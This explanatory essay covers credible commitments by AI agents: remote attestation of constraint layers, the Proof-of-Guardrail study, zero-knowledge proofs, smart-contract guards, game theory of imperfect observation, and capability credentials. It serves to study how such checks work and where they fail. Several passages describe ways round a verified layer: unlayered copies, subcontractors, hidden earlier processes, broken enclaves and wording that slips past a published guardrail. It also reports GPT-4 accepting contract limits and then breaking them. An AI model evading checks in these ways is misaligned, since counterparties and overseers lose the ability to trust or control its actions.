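Even if the registry agrees to reject any transfer of the domain name that lacks the layer's signature, the buyer doesn't know which program holds the signing key. The seller could publish a ten-line price check for the buyer to read, then run a different program that signs any transfer the seller wants.

The buyer needs evidence from something on the seller's machine that the seller doesn't control. Remote attestation provides this evidence through a signed statement from the hardware or its operator that identifies the program the machine loaded.

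### Remote attestation step by step

The statement comes from a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a part of a computer that the processor isolates, so that even the machine's own operating system can't read or change what runs there. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists products of this kind from Intel, AMD, Arm, IBM and Amazon, among others. For the price floor, the procedure would be:

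1. The seller publishes the layer's source code, with exact instructions for building the program from it.
2. The buyer, or an expert the buyer hires, reads the source and builds the program. The build has to be reproducible, meaning that anyone who follows the instructions gets the same file down to the last bit.
3. The buyer computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Changing 80 to 50 in the source would give a different hash.
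4. The seller loads the program into an enclave, and the hardware computes the hash of what it has loaded. This hash is called the measurement.
5. The buyer sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
6. The hardware signs a document containing the measurement and the nonce.
7. The buyer checks the signature against the hardware maker's published certificate, checks that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with its own hash.

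The nonce prevents the seller from running the right program on Monday, saving the signed document, and showing it to the buyer on Friday after switching programs. If the build were not reproducible, the buyer's hash would never match, and the buyer would have to trust the seller for the expected value.

The seller can't forge the document because it doesn't have the signing key. On Intel's SGX processors, that key derives from a random secret in the chip's fuses, and only one special enclave can use it (*TeeMAF*, 2026). With Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the certificate chain leads to Amazon.

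*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a public record to these steps. Its system protects traffic between AI agents and the companies whose models they use. This traffic often passes through a router, an intermediary that can read and rewrite it. The router's operator signs each release's source, build instructions and hash, then posts them to a log that allows only additions. The customer's software accepts a hash only if it appears in the log, so the operator can't easily give one customer a different version secretly.

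Only the 851 lines that handle customers' messages run inside the enclave. Billing and account management stay outside, because a hash of the whole router would identify a program too large for most customers to read. For the same reason, it makes sense to put the price check in the enclave and leave the seller's neural network on an ordinary server. On Amazon hardware, the enclave added about 2 milliseconds to a small request, compared with running the same code outside it. Opening an attested session took another 12 milliseconds.

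### A signing key that stays inside the layer

These steps show that a genuine enclave somewhere is running the price check, but the buyer might be negotiating with something else. An unbound agent could pass the buyer's nonce to the enclave and return the signed document, and everything in the document would be correct.

To prevent this, the layer creates a pair of keys when it starts. It signs with the private key, which stays in the enclave, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. The layer gives the hardware a hash of the public key, and the hardware includes the hash in the signed document. The buyer then knows that the public key belongs to a program with the expected measurement. An agent outside the enclave can forward the document but can't sign with the private key. Xie and colleagues do the same with the certificate for the encrypted connection, and the customer's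 software sends nothing until all the checks pass.

The key also connects later contracts to the layer. The registry can record the public key once and accept any transfer with a matching signature, without requesting a new attestation each time. The seller can't extract the private key, because the published program contains no command for exporting it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a similar commercial service, Turnkey, whose isolated signer signs a request only if it passes the customer's policy.

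Each signature should cover the buyer's identity and nonce as well as the exact terms of the sale, so that the seller can't reuse it with another buyer.

When the enclave restarts, it loses whatever was in its memory. The layer can then create a new key, and the buyer and the registry have to repeat their checks. Or it can save the old key in sealed form, encrypted so that only the same program on the same chip can read it. The seller stores the sealed file but can't open it. The sealing has to depend on the program's measurement, or a different program on that chip could open the file and take the key.

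A host can also return an older sealed file, which Xie and colleagues avoid by keeping no records between requests. An older file does no harm if the layer only enforces a price floor, because it contains the same key. But if the layer enforces a daily spending limit, restoring that morning's file would erase the record of the day's spending.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses remote attestation to check a developer's claim that its agent runs behind a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's work for unsafe or false content. Users of an online agent can't see whether the developer has switched the guardrail off, and the developer doesn't want to publish the agent's private instructions.

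One solution is a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail and handles all the agent's inputs, tool calls and answers. After the enclave loads and measures the wrapper, the developer adds the private agent, which doesn't change the measurement. For each answer, the hardware can sign a document containing the measurement and a hash of the question and answer. The user can then check the measurement against the wrapper's published source without seeing the agent's instructions.

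The test system used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools, with GPT-5.1 as its model. It ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the agent's answer in another 100. The user's checks detected the tampering every time. The cryptography should guarantee this result, so the trials mainly test whether the software uses the cryptography correctly.

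Running in the enclave made the system noticeably slower:

| Average time | Enclave | Ordinary server | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content check (Llama Guard 3) | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Answer in the content-safety test | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
| Fact check (Loki) | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Answer in the factual test | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

Producing an attestation took another 98 milliseconds, and the user took 5 milliseconds to check it. The percentages are rough because response times varied a lot. In the first test, for example, the standard deviation of the enclave's answer time was 1.7 seconds.

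The enclave needed a machine costing $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary server that could run the agent. That is about $140 a month instead of $8. Most of the difference comes from keeping the guardrail's whole software environment, including a Linux kernel, in the enclave's memory. A layer containing only a price check would probably need a smaller machine. The extra cost could matter to someone running a free chatbot, but would hardly matter to a business selling valuable items.

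In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) report an overhead below 1 per cent for a related system on Intel and Nvidia hardware. The system, an attested version of Anderson's reference monitor, compares an agent's tool calls with a list made for the task and records each decision. Their figure covers the overhead of the attestations, whereas Jin and colleagues compare the whole enclave with an ordinary server, so the results don't conflict. KNOX is meant for regulators, and it relies on the fact that several parties can check the same attestation report without trusting each other.

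### Proof of execution is not proof of safety

Jin and colleagues warn that developers shouldn't advertise the attestation system as proof of safety. In their test, Llama Guard found only 54 per cent of the unsafe cases, and 59 per cent of the cases it flagged were unsafe. An unsafe answer can therefore come with a valid attestation that the guardrail checked it.

Publishing the guardrail also lets a dishonest developer search for wording that it misses. The developer can then use that wording in an agent that gives misleading financial advice, and every attestation will still be valid.

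A price check doesn't make errors of this kind, but a layer that ignores rebates will pass every attestation even while the seller is paying rebates.

The system runs the private agent in the same enclave as the guardrail, so a flaw in the wrapper might let the agent run its own commands and bypass the check. Jin and colleagues suggest letting the developer add only text instructions. When adapting the system to commitments, it would be safer to keep the learned policy outside the enclave.

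Llama Guard itself ran on an outside service. The user can tell from the attested code which service was contacted, but has to trust that service to have run the right model. A price check, by contrast, is small enough to run entirely inside the enclave.

In the Telegram demonstration, the signed hash covered the answer but not the question, so a developer could obtain an attested "yes" to a harmless question and present it as the answer to another one. The general design can include the question in the hash, and a bargaining system would have to include the offer.

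Sahara AI's project page, *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, gives an expected hash for the demonstration, which a user can compare with the signed measurement in seconds. But a user who copies the developer's hash without rebuilding the program learns only that the enclave loaded the program the developer intended.

### Proving that a rule was satisfied

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose the seller promised an earlier customer that nobody else would get the same kind of item for less than 80. The seller now sells one for 85 and wants to show, without disclosing the price, that it kept the promise.

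The seller first publishes a commitment in the cryptographic sense, a value that hides a number but prevents the seller from changing it later:

C = 85·G + r·H

Here G and H are fixed public elements of a mathematical group, and r is a random secret that hides the 85. The customer can compute

C − 80·G = 5·G + r·H,

which is a commitment to the difference between the price and the floor. The seller then proves that the hidden difference lies between 0 and 2³² − 1. At a price of 79 the difference would be −1, which in this arithmetic wraps round to an enormous number outside the range, so the seller couldn't produce a valid proof.

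Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, used this method to prove that a client's trading order was within a $10 million limit without revealing that the order was for $7.35 million. On one ordinary cloud processor, a 32-bit comparison took 6.2 milliseconds to prove and 1.0 millisecond to check, and the proof was 608 bytes.

More complicated rules take much longer to prove. Wei, Ameer and colleagues (2026), in *Prezta*, prove that a program evaluated a whole access policy, including the user's signed identity. Most of their proofs took about 28 seconds to produce on a desktop computer, but only tens of milliseconds to check. They expect a faster method for the signature could reduce the proving time to about 7 seconds. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) gives about 120 seconds to prove one pass through a language model with 7 billion parameters,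 and Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion. Zero-knowledge proofs therefore suit a price check much better than a layer that contains a learned judge.

A proof covers the number in the commitment, which may not be the price the buyer paid. A seller that charged 60 can still commit to 85, unless a bank or someone else with access to the payment signs the commitment. Gopalakrishna proposes having an attested program read the value from its source, but has tested this only with simulated attestations. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out a similar gap for proofs about programs, since a proof that some code is safe doesn't show that the other party's agent is running it.

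In the running example, the buyer can already see that 85 is above 80, but it needs to know that a sale at 60 is impossible. The proof helps with this only if the registry refuses transfers that lack one. With such a registry, the buyer no longer has to care where the layer runs or who made the processor, which is an advantage over attestation.

### Public contracts, neutral hosts and auditors

A smart contract doesn't need attestation, because the computers that maintain the blockchain all run the same public program and compare the results. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) applies this to agents that control money. A separate guard simulates each transaction the agent proposes and attaches limits, such as the minimum amount the wallet must receive. The wallet, itself a smart contract, carries out the transaction and checks the limits in a single step. If the transaction violates any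 limit, the wallet cancels all of it.

This deals with approvals that are out of date by the time the action takes place. In 50 of Ghosh's test attacks, the attacker changed the situation after the guard's check, for example by raising a fee. None of these attacks gained the attacker anything, while a guard that only checked beforehand missed all 50. The design failed in nine of the 90 other attacks, in which the agent made a long series of slightly bad trades that each satisfied the rule. A spending limit kept the losses below $5,000. Ghosh designed both the attacks and the defence and ran them on a private test network, so success rates in real use could be quite different.

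The guard took a median of 163 milliseconds to decide. The on-chain checks raised the transaction's computing cost by 46 per cent. Ghosh converts this increase to between $0.10 and $3.08, depending on network fees, assuming the currency ether is priced at $2,500.

Everyone can read the limits, including an attacker who could exploit them. This helps with a price floor, which the buyer has to see, but it would hurt a buyer's agent with a private maximum of 90, because the seller could ask for 90. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) also warns that rules on a blockchain can be rigid and expensive.

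A neutral host, such as a marketplace or an escrow company, can run the layer on its own machine, hold the signing key, and tell the buyer which rule it is applying. This can keep more information private, since neither side has to show the other its learned policy. The host can also apply rules that would be too complicated to prove. But the buyer has to trust the host, which may be reluctant to report a problem if it earns fees from the same seller every week.

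The host also has to maintain the system. Wei and colleagues developed their proofs partly to replace gateways that control access to industrial equipment. Operators must install these gateways near the equipment and keep them patched and running, and a flaw in one can expose everything behind it.

An auditor can judge whether the published program does what the seller claims, which attestation doesn't address. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults, one at a time, in their relay and asked two AI coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither flagged the fault-free version. This was only a pilot test on one small program, but it suggests that a buyer could get a useful review of a short layer without hiring a specialist.

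An independent audit of Ghosh's system also found a mistake in its rule. The guard counted the amount the agent intended to pay, even if a fee diverted part of it from the recipient. In a later test without the corrected check, all ten attacks of this type succeeded and took between 30 and 90 per cent of each payment.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes how a seller can have the layer's code checked while keeping it secret. An AI auditor reads the code inside an enclave and publishes only a verdict and the code's hash. The buyer then relies on a neural network's judgement, and still needs an attestation that the audited code is the code now running.

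| Evidence | What it establishes | What it can hide | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | An enclave loaded this program | The learned policy | 98 ms per attestation in Proof-of-Guardrail |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed value satisfies the rule | The value | 6 ms for one comparison, about 28 s for an access policy |
| Smart contract | The public rule controls what the contract holds | The policy, but not the rule | About $0.10 to $3 per transaction in Ghosh's estimate |
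| Neutral host | The host vouches for the rule | The policy and details of the rule | Fees and maintenance |
| Audit | A reviewer found no fault in this version | The code, from everyone but the reviewer | The reviewer's time |

For the domain name, an audited price check in an enclave seems the most practical choice. The buyer already knows the rule and the price, so a zero-knowledge proof would hide nothing useful. A smart contract would be at least as good if the registry ran on a blockchain.

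### What a valid attestation leaves open

The buyer has to trust whoever signs the attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence also depends on how well the enclave works and whether the list of expected hashes is up to date. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon both runs the machine and signs the attestation, so the attestation would give little assurance to a buyer negotiating with Amazon. Researchers have also broken enclaves by exploiting flaws in processors or watching for traces that a program leaves as it runs. Someone with physical access to the machine may also be able to defeat the protection.

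The measurement describes the program when it loads. If an attacker later exploits a bug to change how the program behaves, the measurement stays the same. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) reviews attempts to attest behaviour during a run, and proposes checking whether an agent's observed actions fit the job it was authorised to do. If the seller updates the layer, the measurement changes and the buyer has to verify the layer again.

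A harder problem is that the seller can run a second agent with no layer. The buyer checks the first agent and finds the expected layer, while the second sells the item for 60 through another account. No attestation can rule this out, because the hardware measures only the software it loads, not what runs on the seller's other computers.

The registry's restriction on signatures solves this problem for the domain name, because the second agent doesn't have the layer's key. The other methods need a similar restriction. Ghosh's guarantee doesn't apply if the agent holds the wallet's key and can use a function that skips the checks. Gopalakrishna's applies only if the system rejects every request without a proof.

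For a promise of secrecy, the buyer can impose the restriction itself. After checking the attestation, it encrypts the secret with the layer's public key, so that a second agent couldn't read it. This works as long as the seller can't learn the secret some other way and the attested program doesn't pass it on.

Some promises don't depend on any single key, account or secret. If a manufacturer promises never to sell a mass-produced item below 80, any of its agents with access to the warehouse can break the promise. Attesting one sales agent shows almost nothing about the others. The buyer would do better with an ordinary contract that makes the manufacturer pay damages if any agent sells below 80.

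## How much is the commitment worth if the check is imperfect or costly?

In the running example, the buyer offers 80 if it is at least 2/3 sure that the floor binds. So far we have taken that belief as given. But the seller chooses whether to run the layer, and it takes the buyer's checking into account. If the check sometimes errs or costs the buyer something, the seller may do better without the layer, and a buyer who realises this will lower its offer.

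### Bagwell's argument

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing a commitment eliminates the advantage of making it. The payoffs below, in German marks, come from *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998), which uses a game modelled closely on Bagwell's example. A leader chooses S or C. A follower receives a signal about that choice, then also chooses S or C.

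| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | Leader 4.80, follower 2.40 | Leader 1.60, follower 0.80 |
| **Leader plays C** | Leader 6.40, follower 3.20 | Leader 3.20, follower 4.80 |

The leader earns more from C whatever the follower does, and the follower earns more by matching the leader. If the follower can't see the leader's choice, both play C and the leader earns 3.20. If the follower sees it perfectly, the leader can play S, the follower matches it, and the leader earns 4.80. Commitment is worth the difference, 1.60.

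Now suppose the signal is wrong one time in a hundred:

1. Assume that the leader is certain to play S in equilibrium.
2. A follower who knows this and receives the signal C concludes that the signal is wrong, and plays S anyway.
3. The follower therefore plays S after either signal.
4. The leader can then switch to C and earn 6.40, so the assumption in step 1 fails.

The only pure-strategy equilibrium (one in which neither side randomises) has both sides playing C. A signal that is right 99 per cent of the time is then worthless, because the follower is already sure what the leader will do and ignores it.

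The price floor has the same structure if the layer costs the seller anything to run. If it costs 1, an offer of 80 gains the seller 39 with the layer and 40 without it. A buyer who is sure the layer is there treats a failed check as a glitch and still offers 80, so the seller does better by leaving the layer out. The only pure-strategy equilibrium has no layer and an offer of 40.

### An equilibrium with rare lapses

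Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out randomised strategies. They showed that the game always has an equilibrium in randomised strategies whose outcome is close to that of full commitment when the noise is small.

In Huck and Müller's version with 1 per cent noise, the leader plays S 99 per cent of the time. The follower always plays S after the signal S, and about 49 per cent of the time after the signal C. The leader plays C as often as the signal is wrong, so the signal C is equally likely to follow either move, which gives the follower a reason to sometimes play C in response. The leader earns 4.78 on average, and 4.60 even with 10 per cent noise.

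With a price floor and 1 per cent noise, the seller runs the layer about 99.5 per cent of the time. After a failed check, the buyer offers 40 only about 2.6 per cent of the time, but this risk of losing 40 is enough to offset the 1 the seller would save by not running the layer. The seller's average gain is just under 39, so the noise costs it almost nothing.

However, the equilibrium with no layer still exists. Van Damme and Hurkens give a theory for choosing between equilibria that selects the one near full commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, reach a weaker conclusion for games with more players. Except for special payoffs, small noise leaves at least one outcome of the noiseless game approximately intact.

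Bagwell's argument also assumes that the buyer is completely sure, before seeing the check, whether the seller has a layer, which is unrealistic. Suppose 5 per cent of sellers carelessly run no layer and the rest run one. With 1 per cent noise, a failed check reduces the buyer's belief that the seller has a layer to about 16 per cent, so the buyer offers 40. A seller who skips the layer to save 1 now usually loses 40. If slightly more than half a per cent of sellers are careless, the buyer will act on a failed check, and the commitment works without any randomising.

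### What people did with a noisy signal

Huck and Müller tested the prediction on 120 economics students in Berlin, with 40 at each of three noise levels. Students kept the same role for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. In the noisy versions, the leader put the choice inside an envelope and drew a numbered chip. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true or the false signal on the outside. Another 22 students played ten rounds with 10 per cent noise.

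| Leaders who played S | First round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 77% |
| 1% noise | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 83% |
| 10% noise | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 51% |
| 10% noise, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 71% |

Bagwell's equilibrium had some support in the first round with 10 per cent noise, but players moved away from it as they gained experience. It predicts that followers will ignore the signal S and play C, which they did in only 16 of 212 cases. Most followers treated the signal as accurate, and leaders learned to expect this. The leaders' final choices were consistent with van Damme and Hurkens' equilibrium, but followers saw the signal C too rarely for a good test of its prediction about followers.

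The group with 1 per cent noise had a better record than the group with none. Huck and Müller think that students with perfect signals got bored and varied their play for its own sake. That is plausible, but it also shows the limits of an experiment with small groups playing for a few marks.

The commitment survived because the followers didn't reason the way Bagwell's follower does. An AI buyer might reason further and decide to ignore a failed check, or it might follow a rule such as "no valid attestation, no offer above 40". If the seller knows the buyer follows this rule, step 2 of the argument fails.

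### Failed checks and forged ones

In the games above, the check is as likely to reject a seller with a genuine layer as to accept a seller without one. With attestation, the first error is much more likely. A genuine layer can fail the check because, for example, a server is down or a certificate has expired, while a seller without the layer can pass only by forging the hardware's signature or breaking the enclave.

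This asymmetry helps the seller. Suppose genuine layers fail 1 per cent of checks and forgery is impossible. A pass then proves that the layer is there, so even a buyer who had been sure there was no layer has to offer 80 after seeing a pass. The equilibrium with no layer disappears, because the seller could install the layer and collect 80 nearly every time. In the only remaining equilibrium, the seller almost always runs the layer and gains just under 39.

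If forgery succeeds one time in a million, the equilibrium with no layer is possible again, but only if the buyer initially thinks the chance that the layer is there is below about two in a million. Few buyers would start with so much doubt. A seller can also repeat a check that failed by accident.

All this concerns which program is running. An attestation carries no information about whether the seller also has a second signing key.

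### Contracts the other side cannot see

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, studied commitments of this hidden kind. A principal hires an agent to play against an opponent who cannot observe the agent's contract. For example, a seller might pay its negotiator only for sales at 80 or more. If the buyer could read the contract, it would raise its offer. Since it can't, its offer doesn't depend on the contract, and the principal may as well choose the contract that is best against that offer. Katz concluded that hidden contracts therefore add no new equilibrium outcomes to the game.

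The equilibria the game "already had" include some that rest on threats the seller would not carry out. Without any contract, "the seller refuses anything below 80, and the buyer offers 80" is an equilibrium in the weak sense that neither side gains by changing its plan alone, but an unbound seller who actually received an offer of 60 would take it. *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information* (Gerratana and Koçkesen) describes later results showing that a hidden contract can make the threat credible, because the negotiator really would refuse. But a hidden contract can support a price of 50 in the same way. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007) extends the analysis to cases where both sides can sign contracts, and again a wide range of outcomes is possible. A hidden floor therefore helps the seller only if the buyer happens to expect it, and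 installing the floor does not create that expectation. If the floor also costs 1 to run, a seller who expects an offer of 80 will leave it out.

Katz's negative result holds only under conditions that he thought would typically fail. One condition is that everyone knows some contract would solve the ordinary problems between principal and agent, such as getting the agent to work hard and deciding who bears the risk. When no such contract exists, terms that the principal adopts purely to manage these problems can also bind the agent credibly.

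This exception seems important for constraint layers. A company may cap its purchasing agent's payments because it fears that hackers will take over the agent. A supplier can believe in that cap without proof, since the company wants it anyway. But buyers would need proof of a price floor that a seller installs only to impress them.

Visible contracts do have an effect, though people seem reluctant to use them fully. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007) summarises an experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy in which one player proposed how to split some money and the other accepted or refused. Responders who could send a delegate with a visible pay contract received 48.8 per cent of the money, up from 39.2 per cent. In theory they could have written a contract that secured nearly all of it, but none of them did.

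### Paying to look

*The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs* (Vardy, 2004) studies games in which the follower has to pay to observe the leader. Commitment can fail in these games even when the observation is perfect. A buyer who expects to find the layer has no reason to pay to check for it, and a seller who knows the buyer won't check leaves the layer out.

According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, commitment loses all its value in many standard market games when looking at the leader's action has even a small cost. The players' equilibrium payoffs are then the same as if the action were invisible. The value of commitment returns if the players are boundedly rational, which makes sense because a follower has more reason to look at a leader who makes mistakes.

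The price floor involves a simpler choice, and an equilibrium with occasional checks can preserve its value. If looking costs the buyer 0.40, the buyer looks in one deal out of 40 and otherwise offers 80 without looking. The seller omits the layer in one deal out of 100. Neither can do better:

- Omitting the layer saves the seller 1, but the one-in-40 chance of a check costs it 40/40 = 1 on average.
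- Looking costs the buyer 0.40, and the one-in-100 chance of finding no layer gains it 40/100 = 0.40 on average, since it can then offer 40 instead of 80.

The seller's average gain is 39, the same as if looking were free and the buyer always looked. As with noise, another equilibrium has no layer and no looking. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studies contests where the follower can pay for a more precise signal, and finds an equilibrium similar to the first that also preserves the full value of commitment.

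The buyer will pay at most 13.33 to check the layer. That is how much checking adds to the buyer's expected gain at a belief of 2/3, where the buyer is undecided and checking helps most. If an expert charges 50 to read the layer's source code, no single buyer will hire one for this deal, and a floor that depends on such reviews is worthless. Buyers could share one published review, although each would prefer the others to pay for it.

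Verifying an attestation takes far less than that. Users in Jin and colleagues' test needed 5 milliseconds. In strict theory, even this delay is enough for Vardy's problem to arise, but software doesn't usually decide afresh each time whether to check. A developer switches the check on once and it runs for every deal, so the seller faces a buyer that always checks, whatever it expects to find.

The other checks still take a lot of work, because somebody has to read the registry's rules, look for rebates and ask about second keys. A buyer who expects to find nothing wrong will be tempted to skip them. Vardy's problem is therefore likely to reappear wherever the arrangement needs human judgement.

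Cheaper information should help the seller in another way. In *Information and endogenous first mover advantages in the ultimatum game* (2007), Poulsen models a population of responders with minimum acceptable offers and proposers who may learn those minimums. The responders' share grows as correct information becomes more likely and cheaper.

### Refusing to look

A buyer may also refuse to check whether a seller has a price floor, even when checking is free. The buyer gains more from a seller without a floor, so it wants the seller to know that the buyer will never see proof of one.

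Poulsen's own experiment shows how such a refusal can benefit the player who makes it. Two players divided 100 points. Player A made a demand, then player B made one, and both got nothing if the demands added up to more than 100. If B saw that A had demanded 80, B's best reply was to demand 20. But if B announced beforehand that it would not look at A's demand, both players had good reason to demand 50.

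The 36 players in B's role took time to learn not to look. More than 60 per cent chose to look at first, but fewer than 15 per cent did so near the end of the 15 rounds. Those who refused earned 46.3 points on average, against 31.2 for those who looked. Refusing helped only when A knew about it. In another version, where A didn't learn whether B had refused, refusing earned 21.4 points and looking earned 33.7.

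A buyer could use this against the price floor by running software that discards every attestation and proving to the seller that it does so. A seller who decides on a floor separately for each buyer would then not set one for this buyer. But a seller who has the same floor for all its customers has no reason to remove it for one buyer, who will offer 40, lose the item and miss a gain of 20.

People sometimes decline free information even without such an audience. In *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, Poulsen and Tan (2007) let proposers learn the responder's minimum acceptable offer for free. Many declined and offered half, though more proposers chose to learn the minimum as the experiment went on.

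Leskelä infers that AI systems will find it easier to make credible promises of cooperation than credible threats, because many ways of proving one's intentions require some work from the other side. Someone who expects to benefit from a promise will do that work, while the target of a threat can refuse to listen. She compares the threatener to a kidnapper, who could hardly get a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. She makes an exception for simple mechanisms, which need less cooperation to understand.

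An attested constraint layer falls under this exception. The threatener can send the evidence unasked, and checking it takes almost no effort. The target can still discard the evidence, but it has to set up its software to do so and make this known before the threatener commits. If the threatener has already given an automatic layer control of its means of destruction, a target that hasn't looked at the evidence will suffer the harm anyway. Leskelä calls it unwise to commit to a threat that the target ignores, but an agent could do so by mistake.

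Even so, her conclusion probably holds, for a reason connected with Vardy's problem. A buyer who wants the seller to keep a promise, such as not selling the item elsewhere before Friday, gains by making its own checks automatic and telling the seller so. The seller is then no longer tempted to leave the layer out. The target of a threat has no reason to help the threatener commit in this way.

### Enforced contracts among AI agents

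Several studies have tested how AI agents use contracts that always work. In the best known, *Get It in Writing* by Christoffersen and colleagues, agents that learn by trial and error could use contracts that move payments between them. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) summarizes this line of work as showing that agents learn to coordinate reliably through contracts in a large class of games. However, the gains may be very unequal, because one agent can learn to propose a contract that gives it almost all the benefit of cooperating and leaves the others barely better off.

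Flashbots' *FRP-38*, a project inspired by *Get It in Writing*, tested commitment devices with Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a prisoner's dilemma, a game about contributing to a common fund, and a game in which agents harvest apples that grow back only if enough are left. Cooperation rose markedly in the simpler games, but the effect varied in the more complicated ones. GPT-4 several times proposed or accepted limits on harvesting when it had plenty of apples nearby, then harvested them and paid the penalty. The other models rejected contracts more often.

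The models are from 2023 and Flashbots reports no figures in its summary, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would behave. GPT-4's mistake is still instructive. The contract worked perfectly, but GPT-4 had agreed to a bad one, and enforcement makes such mistakes more harmful.

All these experiments assume the enforcement that a real counterparty has to verify. The program that runs the game also applies the contract, so no agent can keep a second key, pay a rebate outside the record or show one contract and run another. The results are therefore evidence about agents whose p is already 1.

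Sun and colleagues criticise research on cooperative AI for often assuming a trusted mediator. In practice, they argue, the mediator could take bribes to misreport what an agent is running, and no single agent could prove it. Real systems mostly monitor agents and penalise breaches instead of preventing them, which works badly when a single breach can be very profitable. They mention losses of $20 million from exploits of this kind. They propose testing cooperative agents on public blockchains, where contracts control real money and other participants are already trying to take it.

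## Does the layer bind delegates, copies and successors?

Suppose the seller's agent passes all four of the buyer's checks, but the seller also runs a second agent, which clears old stock and has no layer. The second agent lists the same item at 50, and the buyer takes it.

The first agent has kept its promise not to sell below 80, but the seller has still sold the item for 50. A constraint layer binds only the actions that pass through it, not the principal's aims or anyone else who acts for the principal.

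The buyer gains 50 from this sale, compared with 20 at the first agent's floor of 80, and the seller gains 10. Let q be the probability that a buyer who turns down the first agent finds another that will sell at 50. The buyer does better to walk away if 50q > 20, or q > 0.4. This assumes that walking away ends the talks with the first agent. If that agent would still accept 80 next week, the buyer loses nothing by looking for another agent first, so even a small q makes looking worthwhile. Once the buyer has left, the principal also prefers a sale at 50 to no sale, so it has little reason to shut the second agent down.

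*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes the legal doctrine of apparent authority, which can make a principal responsible for an agent's act if an outsider would reasonably think the agent had permission. In one of the paper's examples, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot had given, and lost. It is unsettled how this doctrine will apply to more autonomous agents, but the seller would probably struggle to cancel the sale at 50 on the grounds that another agent had a price floor.

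### Four ways past a working layer

The bound agent can't accept 60 itself, but it can hire a subcontractor, such as a broker's agent, to find a buyer and close at the best price available. That request contains no price, so the price check lets it through, and the broker sells at 60 from its own account. Because the request passed through the layer, a better rule could have blocked it or attached conditions.

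The principal may run a copy of the learned policy without the layer. The network is a file, so a copy bargains as well as the original. If the principal also gives it the customer records and passwords, the copy can do everything the original could. Its actions don't pass through the layer, so a better rule in the layer would not constrain it. The copy may also have existed before the promise was made. In a footnote to the forum version of her essay, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä points out that an agent can describe its intentions truthfully while leaving out processes it started earlier, which are now separate from it.

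If the principal replaces the policy with a newer model behind the same layer, the floor still holds, because the proof requires no assumptions about the network. This is an advantage over training the promise into the weights, which doesn't guarantee that the next network will inherit it. But a new model often comes with new software, accounts and tools. If the old agent closed sales through an offer-accepting function and the new one uses a general checkout tool, the price check may never run, even though it is unchanged.

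Finally, the principal may deal with the buyer directly and agree to 50. Schelling's messenger was a good commitment device because his principal was too far away to send new instructions in time. An AI agent's principal is usually easy to reach, and a buyer the agent refuses can ask to speak to the principal.

### Permissions that can only shrink

When the bound agent hires a subcontractor, it can limit the permissions it hands over. In computer security, a capability is a credential that grants its permissions to whoever holds it. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a capability that any holder can narrow but none can widen.

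Their construction uses a keyed hash, HMAC(key, message), which is a short code that nobody can compute without the key. Suppose the item is the domain name from the earlier example, and the registry has a secret key K. A credential to transfer the name could grow like this:

s₀ = HMAC(K, serial number)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "price at least 80")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "before Friday")

Each code is the key for the next. The subcontractor receives the serial number, the two conditions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. It can add "price at least 90" by computing the next code from s₂, then pass the narrower credential to a subcontractor of its own. Removing "before Friday" would require s₁, which the subcontractor can't work out from s₂.

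When someone presents the credential, the registry recomputes the chain from K and checks each condition against the requested transfer. All the conditions have to hold, so adding "price at least 50" doesn't loosen the earlier ones. The floor therefore applies to subcontractors' subcontractors, even if none of them is honest or runs a layer. A condition can also require fresh proof from another service, such as the layer's approval for each transfer, however many agents the credential has passed through.

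Narrowing a credential creates a new one and leaves the old one intact, which is a weakness for a commitment. A seller who still has s₀ can give every agent a credential containing the floor and then sell at 50 itself. This is harmless when an owner only wants to share access safely, as Birgisson and colleagues intended. For a commitment, the registry has to write the floor into the credential before issuing it and give the seller no broader credential. The buyer also has to ask the registry whether the conditions are genuine, because only the service that issued a standard macaroon can check it. The paper outlines a public-key version that avoids this.

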